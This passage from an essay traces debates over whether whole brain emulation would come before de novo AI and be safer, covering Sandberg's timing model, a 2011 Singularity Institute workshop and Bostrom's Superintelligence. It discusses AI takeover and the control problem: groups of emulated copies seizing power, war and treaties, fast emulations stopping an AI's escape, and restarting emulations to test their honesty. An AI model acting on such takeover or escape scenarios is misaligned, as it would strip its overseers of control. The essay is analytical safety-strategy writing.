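6. It takes the latest of the three finishing dates.

Suppose scanning research begins in 2030 and succeeds in 2042, the neuroscience is ready in 2055, and computing power becomes sufficient in 2058. Emulation then arrives in 2058, because hardware is the bottleneck.

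Emulation never arrived in 20 percent of the scenarios, because computing power leveled off too soon. Among the rest, half had it by 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent had it before 2040. Emulation therefore arrived by 2064 in about 40 percent of all scenarios. This figure assumes that brains are computable and that scans can capture what matters, because Sandberg saw no way to put a probability on those assumptions.

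He also ran the model with an older set of computing data, and with a curve that never flattens:

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Scenarios where hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The steady curve gives the latest dates because it follows the long-run average and misses the faster progress after 2000. Changing the shape of this one curve moves the median by 51 years, nearly twice the span of the middle half of the dates in the main version, so the spread in any single version greatly understates the uncertainty. Sandberg said readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the inputs were largely his own guesses. He was least sure about neuroscience, where he doubted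 anyone could estimate the time to success before learning what kind of problem it was.

The model is more useful for showing how the order of the breakthroughs could matter. Hardware came last in 56 percent of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If hardware came last, people would probably see emulated animals years before emulated humans. If neuroscience came last, the field could seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, when computers were already powerful enough to run huge numbers of emulations or very fast ones. In 1994, Hanson had urged haste to avoid this kind of abrupt change.

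### A feasibility study with other uses

According to the roadmap, emulation requires better automation and a great deal of money but no fundamentally new technology, if a model at the level of neurons and synapses is detailed enough and researchers can learn to infer what those parts do. Sandberg and Bostrom called the document a first draft and said much of it was speculative.

The roadmap gives no reason to think that emulation would arrive before de novo AI, because it contains no AI forecast to compare with its emulation dates. Sandberg's model doesn't contain one either. The roadmap also mentions AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. Anyone who used these dates to defend the forecast claim had to get a late date for AI from elsewhere, as Hanson did with his survey.

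Hayworth's interview points to a further difficulty for the forecast. He agreed with most of the roadmap's main conclusions and accepted that people could in principle emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, but he seriously doubted that it would happen that way. He expected neuroscientists to understand the brain very deeply first, because the experiments that reveal how it works are much simpler than a human emulation. They would then know which details to leave out. For example, some cells in the cortex seem to limit how many of their neighbors are active at once, and he thought a programmer would impose that limit directly instead of modeling the cells.

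Hayworth was discussing how to achieve uploading and drew no conclusion about AI, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a high-level understanding of the brain would probably let people build AI. If both points are right, people would know enough to build brain-inspired AI before the first human emulation. Hanson's argument from porting software would then be much weaker, because it depended on copying a mind before anyone understood one.

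The roadmap has no argument for the safety claim, and parts of it could count against the policy claim. Its opening list of reasons to study emulation includes neuromorphic engineering, which could use partial results to improve AI. It also says that efficient simulations of cortical circuits and learning rules could help AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom presented this spillover as a benefit, but Salamon treated it as a reason to doubt that speeding up the research was a good idea.

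People who held the forecast or safety claims cited the roadmap anyway, because they first had to persuade others that emulation was possible. In her talk, Salamon referred listeners to it for the technical requirements, called it "totally worth reading", and then argued separately that emulations would be safer than AI. The roadmap also came from an institute that her audience already knew for its work on the future of humanity, and it provided numbers, while earlier discussions had mostly relied on intuition.

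The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the roadmap as having been "the reference document for this field" fifteen years earlier. The organizers of another Oxford workshop wrote in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) that they knew of no significant or comprehensive evaluation of emulation since the roadmap.

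## The Singularity Institute's case for emulation first and the 2011 workshop

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap treated emulation mainly as an engineering problem. At the Singularity Institute, Salamon and Shulman argued that a world that built emulations first would probably have a better chance of surviving the later arrival of AGI. But in 2011, a workshop of the institute's own people advised against speeding up emulation.

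### Minds that people already understand

In her talk, Salamon gave four reasons why AGI could change the world very fast. Its owners could copy it onto every available computer, and they could run it faster than a brain. Copies of one mind would cooperate more easily than separate people do, and an AI as good at research as its designers could improve itself. She thought most changes on that scale would kill everyone, because possible minds have a far wider range of values than animals do, and few of those values would lead an AI to leave people alone.

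Emulations would share the first three of these properties. Salamon began her case for them with the premise that they are a relatively known quantity. An emulation of a particular person would start with that person's values, while a de novo AI might have almost any values. She did not think this made emulations harmless, and used a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the point.

Shulman added on LessWrong that a team in a hurry would be tempted to skip the safety work on a de novo AI, because the AI might still work very well, even with terrible goals. A careless emulation would more likely not work at all, and one that did work would probably keep most of the original person's motives. He allowed that a damaged emulation could be an exception. That exception may be large, because some people with frontal lobe injuries keep most of their intelligence but lose much of their restraint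 or sympathy, and the same could be true of a functioning emulation.

The next premise was that society could prepare its safety institutions in advance. Salamon proposed using existing psychology to choose whom to emulate. To plan the organizations the emulations would work in, she proposed using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules people have an incentive to follow. Nobody can make these preparations for a de novo AI without knowing what kind of mind it will have.

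Emulation would also let overseers control people much more strictly than any employer can now. They could save a copy of a candidate, test its honesty, then restart it from the saved copy and try a different test. The candidate would remember nothing of the first. Overseers could then confine the most reliable people to narrow roles. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison where a guard might be watching any inmate at any moment. She called such control dystopic and thought moral objections might prevent it, but she expected emulations to have some advantages even without it. For example, they might live indefinitely, which could make them more careful about the distant future, and they would already have seen one radical technological change.

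In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman described copies that control themselves and argued that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. For instance, a copy made for an afternoon's work might accept deletion that evening if it cared mainly about a project its siblings would continue. Such groups could keep agreements that ordinary people would break, including an agreement not to race toward AGI. They could also be very good at seizing power. Salamon herself warned that the copies of a single person might take over the world through business or hacking. Whether such groups made the world safer would therefore depend a great deal on who ran them.

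### A lead of four thousand years

Part of the argument was that emulation could give the leading team more time to work on safety. In an arms race, a team that is only slightly ahead has a reason to cut corners. Salamon imagined a team with a lead of about four years, as the United States once had in nuclear weapons. If that team developed emulation first and had enough hardware to run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, its lead would give them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety, or 400 at a hundred times human speed.

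The lead would have to last, however. The Soviet Union caught up with the American bomb partly by stealing its design, and an emulated research team would be even more tempting to steal, because anyone who copied the files would also get the researchers.

Running emulations at a thousand times human speed requires a large surplus of computing power on the day emulation first works, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hasten emulation. At the rate of progress the roadmap assumed for ordinary computers, a thousandfold speedup takes about 19 years. If extra funding brought emulation forward by 19 years and the hardware budget stayed the same, the emulated researchers would run only at human speed, and their four-year lead would give them just four years of working time. Salamon's example therefore depends on the same surplus hardware that Hanson had hoped to avoid by getting uploads early,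 because he feared the sudden change it would cause.

Emulated researchers would also have to make progress mostly by thinking, since physical experiments would seem a thousand times slower to them. So would their computers, but Salamon thought this would help. She cited Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The worry is that faster computers let people find a working AI by trial and error, without understanding it. But if hardware became twice as fast, emulations would also think twice as fast, so the computing available for each hour of their thought would stay the same. Salamon and Shulman expected this to favor theory over brute force. They also thought fast emulations would find it easier to monitor later, less humanlike AIs.

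Skeptics on LessWrong replied that researchers with slow computers might write more code rather than develop a deep theory of intelligence. Even with such a theory, they added, researchers might learn how to build a powerful AI but not how to give it good values.

### Agreement about safety, doubts about stability

The informal poll at the workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit had already found wide agreement that emulation would be safer. Shulman later recalled that almost everyone there, including himself, Yudkowsky, Hanson and all the Singularity Institute's people, hoped that uploads would come first. The exceptions were people trying to build AGI without making its friendliness their main concern. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed only that emulation would be safer, since Hanson expected uploads to come first and Yudkowsky did not.

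Salamon doubted that a world of emulations would last, since emulated researchers would bring about the second transition unless research somehow stopped for good. Emulations might also change a great deal before then. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a tangled program that is hard to improve systematically, but she pointed out that evolution had improved it by trying variations. Researchers could try biological or educational changes on emulations and immediately copy whatever worked. A worker could return to a copy saved on a very productive day. A government could use the same technique to stop people's goals from ever changing.

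Competition could also erode human values more gradually. Salamon referred to an essay by Bostrom about a world in which people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that normally accompany them. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and several AI risk organizations, raised a related worry at a workshop held by Koene's emulation research organization, the Carboncopies Foundation. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley 2019), he suggested that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage, and that emulation might cause a sudden takeoff in this way even if AGI would not.

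Salamon thought that, with or without emulation, the world would end up in one of a few lasting states: extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a controlled one. Developing emulation first would be better only if it raised the chance of a good state enough to outweigh the dangers of the emulation era itself. She thought it probably would. Bostrom later made the same comparison in more detail.

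Shulman was most hopeful about a world in which emulation let a single authority control the pace of AI development everywhere. That authority could spend billions of subjective years working out how to build a safe AI. He thought this might be the most likely route to a good outcome if safe AI was much harder to build than AI in general, or if nobody could learn to build one without learning to build the other. Such a world would also be dangerously close to the totalitarian outcome on Salamon's list.

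### How emulation research could help AI first

Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. She thought outsiders could do little to affect the pace of hardware development. They could automate more of brain imaging or fund more computational neuroscience, but both risked spillover.

Shulman wrote that many people thought accurate emulations would be a great benefit if they "magically dropped in our laps", but didn't think that pushing the research forward would make the world safer. He gave the example of Yudkowsky, who, by Shulman's account, thought that accurate emulations of specific people offered better odds than whatever other AI was likely to come first. But Yudkowsky also thought that pushing the neuroscience would probably produce brain-inspired AI or crude emulations first, and that these would be much more dangerous.

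Spillover is a risk because emulation research could help AI developers before it produces an emulation. An emulation has to reproduce a whole person, so every important part of the brain must work, and the parts must work together. An AI developer doesn't need anyone's memories or personality and can use any part that proves helpful. Suppose researchers discovered how the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, stores an event after a single experience. They would still be a long way from emulating a human, but a company could try adding the same mechanism to its own AI the following year.

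The gap between partial and full success could last decades. One LessWrong contributor imagined accurately emulating a small mammal's brain of about one gram at a thousandth of normal speed. Emulating a human brain at normal speed would need roughly a million times as much computing power, which would take twenty years to arrive if computing power doubled every year. AI researchers could use those years to learn from the small brain. The contributor hoped that military funding and more efficient programs might shorten the wait to a few years, leaving AI researchers little time to catch up.

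*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents spillover as a dilemma. If a partial understanding of the brain isn't powerful, it hasn't brought emulation much closer. If it is powerful, AI developers will probably use it. But the essay defines emulation research as work that helps people reproduce "the algorithmic structure of the brain that produces intelligence". This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since anyone who understood that structure could use it to design AI. Sandberg and Bostrom, however, had proposed copying the brain's low-level parts without necessarily learning what algorithms those parts carry out.

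Koene opened the Carboncopies workshop by asking whether brain research might reveal the crucial insight that makes superintelligent AI possible. Wiley reports that Koene and Sandberg later discussed the question and concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Wiley suggested this was because emulation depends more on reproducing what neurons do than on understanding the algorithms they carry out together. He said only that it was unclear whether emulation research would play a significant role in AI.

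Wiley's argument is strongest for scanning, since someone can have a complete connectome and still not know how the network recognizes a face. It is weaker for neuron models, and especially for the rules by which synapses change. An emulation needs those rules to learn, and an AI designer could use them to make an AI learn. Someone worried about spillover might therefore fund only scanning. But if Salamon was right that computational neuroscience was the likely bottleneck, better scanning would do little to hasten emulation.

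Others doubted that brain research would help AI even if it produced good models of neurons. One reader of the 2011 workshop's report argued that knowing how a neuron works is about as far from neuromorphic AI as knowing how a transistor works is from ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, noticed that the more neurobiology people knew, the harder they generally thought it would be to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation.

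### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its October 2011 summit and published a short report on it the following year. Most of the institute's people and a few outsiders spent more than ten hours discussing whether to accelerate emulation. They used expert elicitation, which means collecting the judgments of informed people when there is little direct evidence, and acknowledged that their version had many shortcomings. None of the participants appears to have been an academic neuroscientist, a serious gap in a group judging how much neuroscience would help AI.

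The group estimated a roughly 14 percent chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, whether or not it was designed to be friendly. It also thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation. It considered timing the most important tiebreaker, because pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, which seemed to make a good outcome less likely. The group's tentative best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology.

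An example with partly invented figures shows how timing could settle the question. It uses the group's 14 percent chance of a good outcome if de novo AI comes first, and assumes 30 percent if emulation does and 5 percent if neuromorphic AI does. A funding program lowers the chance that de novo AI comes first by 4 percentage points and raises the chances for emulation and neuromorphic AI by 2 points each. The shift to emulation raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.02 × (30 − 14) = 0.32 percentage points, and the shift to neuromorphic AI lowers it by 0.02 × (14 − 5) = 0.18 points, for a net gain of 0.14 points. But if the program also leaves less time to prepare, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 points whichever technology comes first, it does more harm than good.

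The example also shows that spillover matters less when the estimate for de novo AI is low. If de novo AI has only a 14 percent chance of a good outcome, moving to neuromorphic AI can lower that chance by at most 14 points, while moving to emulation might raise it by much more. A pessimist about de novo AI could therefore accept a lot of spillover for a better chance at emulation, provided the research didn't speed everything up too much.

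Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about AI risk on LessWrong, asked whether the same argument about timing meant that humanity should not accelerate de novo AI either. Muehlhauser agreed and said the institute already recommended against accelerating it. So the workshop's advice on emulation partly reflected a general preference for more time. Wei Dai also thought 14 percent was much too optimistic, and wondered whether the participants had counted partial successes.

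At FHI, by contrast, Armstrong said the staff's conflicting views added up to a weak consensus in favor of emulation. He thought a successful emulation would make safe AI tremendously easier to build. Designers could tell an AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would recommend after a thousand subjective years of thought, and emulations fast enough to keep up with the AI could make its escape harder. By May 2014, FHI seemed to have become more cautious. A LessWrong contributor who had spoken to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a project manager there, reported a widespread consensus for slowing all AI research and a view that emulations could be less safe than AIs built on mathematical principles.

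The workshop took place about a year before a deep neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to take deep learning seriously. The Singularity Institute's people had therefore turned against the policy claim before there was much sign that neural networks would overtake emulation. Their reasons concerned spillover and timing, and most would have been just as strong if AI progress had stayed slow.

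### Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov on whether to wait

Three months before the workshop, Wei Dai argued for waiting. In *Some thoughts on singularity strategies* (2011), he thought there must be some level of intelligence below which people would have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that reliably acts on humane values. Humans seemed to him barely smart enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also just smart enough to build a friendly one.

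Wei Dai expected the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI to rise and then fall as its builders became more intelligent. Very limited people couldn't build a superintelligence, and extremely able ones would know how to avoid a disaster. He thought humanity was roughly in between, where the danger was greatest. He suggested creating more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, or developing emulation first and then enhancing the emulated minds. He also suggested trying to delay AI in the meantime. If enhancement went wrong, he thought, the resulting future would probably still partly reflect human values.

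Yudkowsky had made the opposite case in a book chapter that Wei Dai quoted in the discussion. He argued that if AI was much harder than enhancing people, working on Friendly AI in the meantime did no harm. But if AI was easier ("if building a 747 is naturally easier than inflating a bird"), waiting for enhancement could be fatal. Yudkowsky was not very confident of this, and said he might change jobs if someone found a safer and easier way to enhance people. Wei Dai replied that trying to build Friendly AI could do harm if it was much harder than both enhancement and unfriendly AI, because it would draw people and money away from enhancement and its discoveries could help others build unfriendly AI.

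Another reader questioned how much intelligence mattered, since people also rely on accumulated knowledge. A civilization able to invent windmills might eventually invent space shuttles without becoming any smarter. Wei Dai answered that he was thinking about the next hundred years at most. If AGI took longer than that, he expected uploads or enhanced humans to come first without any special effort. A different reader objected that brilliant people might decide to speed up AI, so getting them to reduce the risk would be an alignment problem of its own. Wei Dai had argued that smarter people would see the danger more clearly, but people who understand a danger may still compete.

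Vladimir Nesov, another frequent contributor to LessWrong, thought some organization should plan seriously for emulation without relying on it. It might try to be first to run a team of sped-up, emulated Friendly AI researchers. It could also write better textbooks, so that whoever did the work would be more likely to get it right. Nesov thought this would clearly be a priority in twenty years, but that some of the most useful preparation might be impossible by then.

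He and Wei Dai returned to the subject when the workshop's report came out. Nesov's main objection was that emulation would speed up dangerous AI research along with safety research. Suppose that each year until someone builds a superintelligence, there is a small constant chance *f* that somebody completes a Friendly AI and another small chance *u* that somebody completes an unfriendly one. The chance that the friendly one comes first is about *f*/(*f* + *u*). If *f* is 1 percent and *u* is 4 percent, that is 20 percent. If emulation makes all research a thousand times faster, both rates rise by the same factor, so a superintelligence arrives sooner but the chance that it is friendly is still 20 percent.

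Emulation improves the odds only if it helps safety researchers more than their competitors. This might happen if a careful group controlled the first emulations, as in Salamon's example of the four-year lead. Nesov doubted that such a group could get more emulated researchers than all other AI projects combined, and saw no reason to think that doing so would be easier than solving Friendly AI beforehand.

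Wei Dai answered that the race for emulation would at least be fairer. Friendly AI was so much harder than unfriendly AI that its researchers would need an enormous advantage to finish first without emulation. Everyone trying to build the first emulation would face the same technical problem, so a small lead might be enough. The winner would then have so much power that they would have little reason to rush into AGI, even if they hadn't cared about safety at first.

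Nesov thought people might rush into it anyway, out of "natural stupidity". He wanted researchers to develop Friendly AI theory far enough before emulation arrived that a deliberate delay would seem respectable. Wei Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because he thought it helped unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. He thought emulation research was more promising because he guessed that more of its topics would contribute little to neuromorphic AI.

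## Bostrom's assessment in Superintelligence (2014)

By the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the Singularity Institute's workshop had already advised against speeding up emulation. The book brought the same questions to a much wider audience. Bostrom thought the arrival of AI would probably go better in a world that already had emulations. But he doubted that emulation would come first, that the overall risk would be lower if it did, and that funding it was a good way to achieve it.

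Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He thought interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Networks and genetic selection might produce a weak form at most, and genetic selection, though clearly feasible, would be slow. That left AI and emulation as the serious candidates for anything far beyond human ability.

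### Why AI would probably come first

Bostrom still accepted most of what he and Sandberg had written in the roadmap. Emulation needed a lot of engineering but no theoretical breakthrough, so he saw a strong case that it would eventually succeed. AI was harder to judge. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone would soon find the right insight and write a self-improving AI on an ordinary personal computer. Emulation could not surprise people like this, and he was confident it was at least fifteen years off.

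Bostrom nevertheless thought it fairly likely that AI would arrive first even if emulation research went quickly, because discoveries from that research could spill over into AI. He believed that the brain relies on a limited number of basic mechanisms, perhaps very few, and that neuroscience would eventually find them all. AI designers wouldn't have to wait for the full set, and could combine the first few with purely artificial methods. Yudkowsky had expected AI designers to succeed first through their own understanding of intelligence, whereas Bostrom thought emulation research might supply what they lacked.

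The first working emulation would probably also be a poor one. Bostrom distinguished three grades. A high-fidelity emulation keeps the original person's knowledge, skills and values. A distorted one can do most of the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are not human. A generic one is more like an infant, able to learn but without anyone's memories. In an endnote, he suggested that the distinction between emulation and neuromorphic AI may depend on whether the system reproduces human values and ways of thinking, since that is what matters for safety. By this standard, a program made by scanning a lawyer's brain could draft excellent contracts and still be neuromorphic AI rather than an emulation.

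Bostrom didn't claim to know how closely the first human-level AI would resemble a brain. He wrote that AI might be like flight, which people achieved by artificial means, or like combustion, which they first mastered by copying natural fires. Combustion partly answers Yudkowsky's demand for cases in which copying came before understanding, though a fire is not a living thing.

Müller and Bostrom also polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people attending two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They invited 549 people and got 170 responses. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents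 could choose any number of the 17 options.

Overall, 29 percent of respondents chose emulation, compared with 46 percent of those at the AGI conferences and none of the most-cited researchers. No other option divided the groups significantly. "Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" was chosen by 42 percent overall, so the most-cited researchers apparently expected studying the brain to help, but not copying a whole one. This fits Bostrom's forecast rather well.

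The zero is limited evidence because only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers responded. Even if those 29 were a random sample, up to about a tenth of the 100 could have favored emulation. The 46 percent comes from 72 people at conferences that FHI had hosted or organized in Oxford, where emulation was a familiar subject. Those attendees gave emulation about two-thirds of all the ticks it received.

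Müller and Bostrom also didn't ask whether emulation was possible, when it would arrive, whether it would come before AI or whether it would be safer. Someone who expected the first emulation in 2100 might have left the box empty because other methods would reach human-level AI sooner. Respondents who ticked it might have expected only that attempts at emulation would teach AI designers something useful. Müller and Bostrom described the options as an eclectic mix and attached little importance to the particular list.

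The poll provided dates for AI, which the roadmap had lacked. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most jobs would exist by 2040, and the median among the most-cited researchers was 2050. Sandberg's model put the median date for emulation at 2064, even after excluding scenarios in which it never arrived. The comparison is rough because the poll's definition would also include emulations.

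### Three supposed safety advantages

Bostrom was mainly concerned with the control problem, which is how to make sure a superintelligence does what its makers intend. He wrote that emulation becomes more tempting the harder this problem looks for AI. He examined three reasons for thinking that emulation would be safer than AI.

One argument for emulation, which Salamon had also given, was that people would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's. Bostrom found this plausible for an unmodified emulation. But knowing what a person can do isn't enough to predict how their mind will respond to changes meant to make it smarter. For example, a change that improved an emulation's concentration might also make it indifferent to other people. Competent programmers who cared about safety might build an AI whose response to changes was easier to predict. Bostrom's objection therefore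 depends largely on AI designers understanding what they build.

Another supposed advantage was that emulations would inherit human motives. Bostrom replied that capturing a person's values might take a very accurate emulation, and that human values were only limited reassurance, since people can be selfish and cruel. Even someone chosen for exceptional virtue might behave differently after becoming far more intelligent, in unfamiliar surroundings, with a chance to take over the world. He granted that an emulation was at least more likely to have recognizably human goals than an AI whose only goal was making paperclips.

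In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) thought that people would be more likely to survive a bad emulation than a bad AI, because brains tolerate small faults and psychologists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies. He also pointed out that the world contained seven billion minds of human ability and none had taken it over. This comparison is weak, because none of those people could copy themselves or think a thousand times faster. Eth's better argument was that the brain is messy, so an emulation would be hard to improve quickly and people might have time to stop it.

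The remaining advantage was a slower takeoff, a more gradual rise from human-level machines to superintelligence. Bostrom said it wasn't clear why emulation would slow the takeoff, but he suggested two possible reasons. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI can, so there might be less surplus hardware when they first worked. An AI might also absorb all the available computers into one integrated mind, while emulations would gain only speed and numbers from more hardware. A slower takeoff would give people more time to react. But it would also make it more likely that several powers would compete with none in charge, a *multipolar* outcome that Bostrom doubted was desirable.

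Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), written for an online reading group on the book, gave a reason to expect abrupt progress toward emulation instead. Most technologies improve in small steps, but copying a brain is more like stealing a finished technology. If an advanced civilization kept its nanotechnology in a locked building nearby, better lockpicks would give people no nanotechnology until one opened the door, and then they would have a great deal of it at once. The following year, in *Superintelligence 27*, Grace again cited the chance of abrupt progress as a reason to doubt that an emulation transition would be slower than an AI one.

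Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed. He guessed that emulation was particularly likely to cause a big jump in capabilities, but he told Grace that learning principles from the brain and copying it in detail lie on a continuum. As neuroscience improved, researchers could reproduce particular human abilities or improve other kinds of AI long before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a worker. He therefore thought emulation was somewhat unlikely, and expected AI progress to speed up as people learned more from the brain. A sudden jump could still happen if neuroscience stayed poor while imaging and computers became good enough to copy a brain.

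Christiano's argument makes it difficult to hope that emulation will arrive both before AI and gradually. If emulation researchers learn little about intelligence along the way, their work gives AI designers little help, but the first emulation may arrive suddenly. Learning more would make the change smoother, but AI may then arrive first. Bostrom, like Sandberg, expected emulated animals to give early warning if computing power was the last thing missing, so in that case emulation could still arrive both first and gradually.

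### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom expected mature AI to be more powerful than emulations, since designers could let its copies exchange skills directly and leave out parts of the brain that are useless in a computer. If emulation came first, humanity would therefore face two dangerous transitions instead of one. With a probability *p*₁ of catastrophe in the first and *p*₂ in the second, given survival of the first, the total is

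*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂.

Suppose, using invented figures, that going directly to AI carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Developing emulation first carries a 15 percent risk, and if the world survives that, a further 30 percent risk when AI arrives. The total risk of the emulation path is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 40.5 percent, slightly higher than going directly to AI, even though each of its two transitions is safer on its own.

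The comparison gets worse for emulation if pursuing it might produce neuromorphic AI instead. If the chance of that is 30 percent and neuromorphic AI carries a 50 percent risk, the total risk becomes 0.7 × 40.5 + 0.3 × 50, or about 43 percent. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was probably the most dangerous kind because its makers, like those of an emulation, could copy pieces of biology without understanding how the whole system worked, but the result would not have human motives.

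The next table changes these assumptions.

| Change to the example | Risk after a push for emulation | Risk of going directly to AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 40% |
| No chance of neuromorphic AI | 40.5% | 40% |
| Emulation itself carries a 5% risk | 38.5% | 40% |
| The second transition carries a 20% risk | 37.4% | 40% |
| The second transition carries a 20% risk, but neuromorphic AI is 60% likely | 42.8% | 40% |
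| Every AI risk is half as high again | 59.8% | 60% |

Eliminating spillover does not quite reverse the result. Making the second transition safer does reverse it, once that transition's risk falls below about 24 percent. Greater pessimism about AI also reverses it, but narrowly. In the last row, all the AI risks rise while the risk from emulation itself stays at 15 percent, so it matters more that emulations would handle AI better than people would.

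The example assumes that the push produces one of the two brain-based technologies. If there were an 80 percent chance that de novo AI would arrive first anyway, the push would raise the total risk only from 40 to about 40.7 percent. Bostrom noted that accelerating emulation changes the order of arrival only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly before emulation.

He had several reasons to think that the second transition would be safer than a direct one. Fast, numerous emulations would be closer to the AI's level and might find it easier to control, especially if they were also smarter than ordinary people. The leading team would also gain time, as in Salamon's example, but Bostrom used more extreme figures, in which a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed gave 50,000 subjective years. But emulation might also start a new technology race, which would leave less room for caution when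 AI arrived. Bostrom concluded that it was very unclear which path was safer overall, and that pursuing emulation first should appeal only to people who were quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI directly.

### Groups of copies and computer security

Both risks on the emulation path depend on the kind of society that emulations would form. Bostrom drew on Shulman's paper about self-sacrificing groups of emulations, or "superorganisms".

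Shulman expected competition to favor these groups because their members' willingness to be deleted would make them more productive. An employer could save a worker's state when the worker was most productive, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold, since nobody would be tired or bored. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. In a market where wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid its rivals for the computers they all needed to stay alive.

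The same willingness to die could make war more attractive. Shulman imagined a state that could destroy its enemy in a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that a disaster. But a superorganism could rebuild its hardware with the spoils and restore its members from saved copies, so the loss would be little worse than a normal day's deletions.

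Superorganisms might also make treaties easier to enforce. Two rival groups could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory to look for forbidden AI research. The inspectors could report violations through short public messages and then return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any military secrets they had seen. Such agreements could eventually unite the groups under one global authority. Shulman thought this would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger of permanent rule by emulations with bad values. He suggested choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, because competition might change their values before any such authority existed.

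Bostrom added that the members of a superorganism need to share a goal but don't need to be copies of one person. This requires a partial solution to the control problem, a way to give many agents the same goal, even if it doesn't work for every goal. A group copied from one person would have a narrower range of talents, although its members could train for different jobs.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) focused on whether emulations could keep control of their computers. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but it is more likely to destabilize relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. A thief who broke into a data center running emulations could gain a captive workforce and the machines to run it on, whereas a thief today may get some files and free processing.

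Like Hanson in 1994, they thought that the effects of emulation would be more gradual, and therefore probably safer, if it arrived earlier. With less confidence, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, since the initial population of emulations would then be larger. Open research would reduce the danger if computers can be made secure, but might increase it if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favored open science and free software.

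These recommendations address the risk from emulation itself and can conflict with Bostrom's concerns about AI. Publishing good neuron models would let every emulation project check and use them, but also give them to every company trying to build neuromorphic AI. Early emulation might arrive more gently but still leave less time to prepare for the second transition.

### When promoting emulation looks better

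Bostrom thought that promoting emulation was most attractive to someone who held all of the following views:

- Humans are very unlikely to solve the control problem for AI.
- Neuromorphic AI, multipolar outcomes and the second transition are not too worrying.
- Emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.
- Superintelligence should arrive neither very early nor very late.

The last condition comes from the many technologies that emulation requires. Since emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, funding it could make a difference mainly if AI also took a long time. Funding emulation might suit someone who wanted superintelligence eventually, as protection against other threats to humanity, but feared that funding AI would bring it about too soon. Bostrom thought the timescales were too uncertain for this to matter much.

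For people who still wanted to promote emulation, Bostrom recommended working on scanning rather than neuron models, because scanning would probably help AI less. Better scanning would also make it easier to emulate many different people instead of many copies of a few. And it would make computing power more likely to be the last obstacle, which would tend to slow the takeoff.

Eth accepted Bostrom's ranking of neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous kind and agreed that a second transition would follow. He still favored emulation first, because he thought that if a team of fast, capable and ethical emulations couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans had even less chance. The emulations could also help an AI learn human values by giving it feedback much faster than biological people can. He admitted that in a competitive economy like Hanson's, employers might select emulations for profitability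 rather than ethics. He supported accelerating emulation only if this did not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He hoped nanoscale probes, which could record activity inside living brains in great detail, would meet this condition, but he acknowledged that they would also help neuroscience in general.

Bostrom also considered the question for people alive today only. He assumed, using arbitrary figures, that 1 percent of them die each year and that the arrival of superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. If it comes a year later, each person has a 99 percent chance of living to see it and then an 80 percent chance of surviving it, or 79.2 percent overall. Having it a year sooner is therefore better for them as long as the risk stays below 20.8 percent, if a friendly superintelligence could keep survivors alive indefinitely. On this view, Bostrom thought, faster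 progress toward emulation was probably desirable even if it made extinction somewhat more likely.

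## The roundworm test and the slow progress of neuroscience

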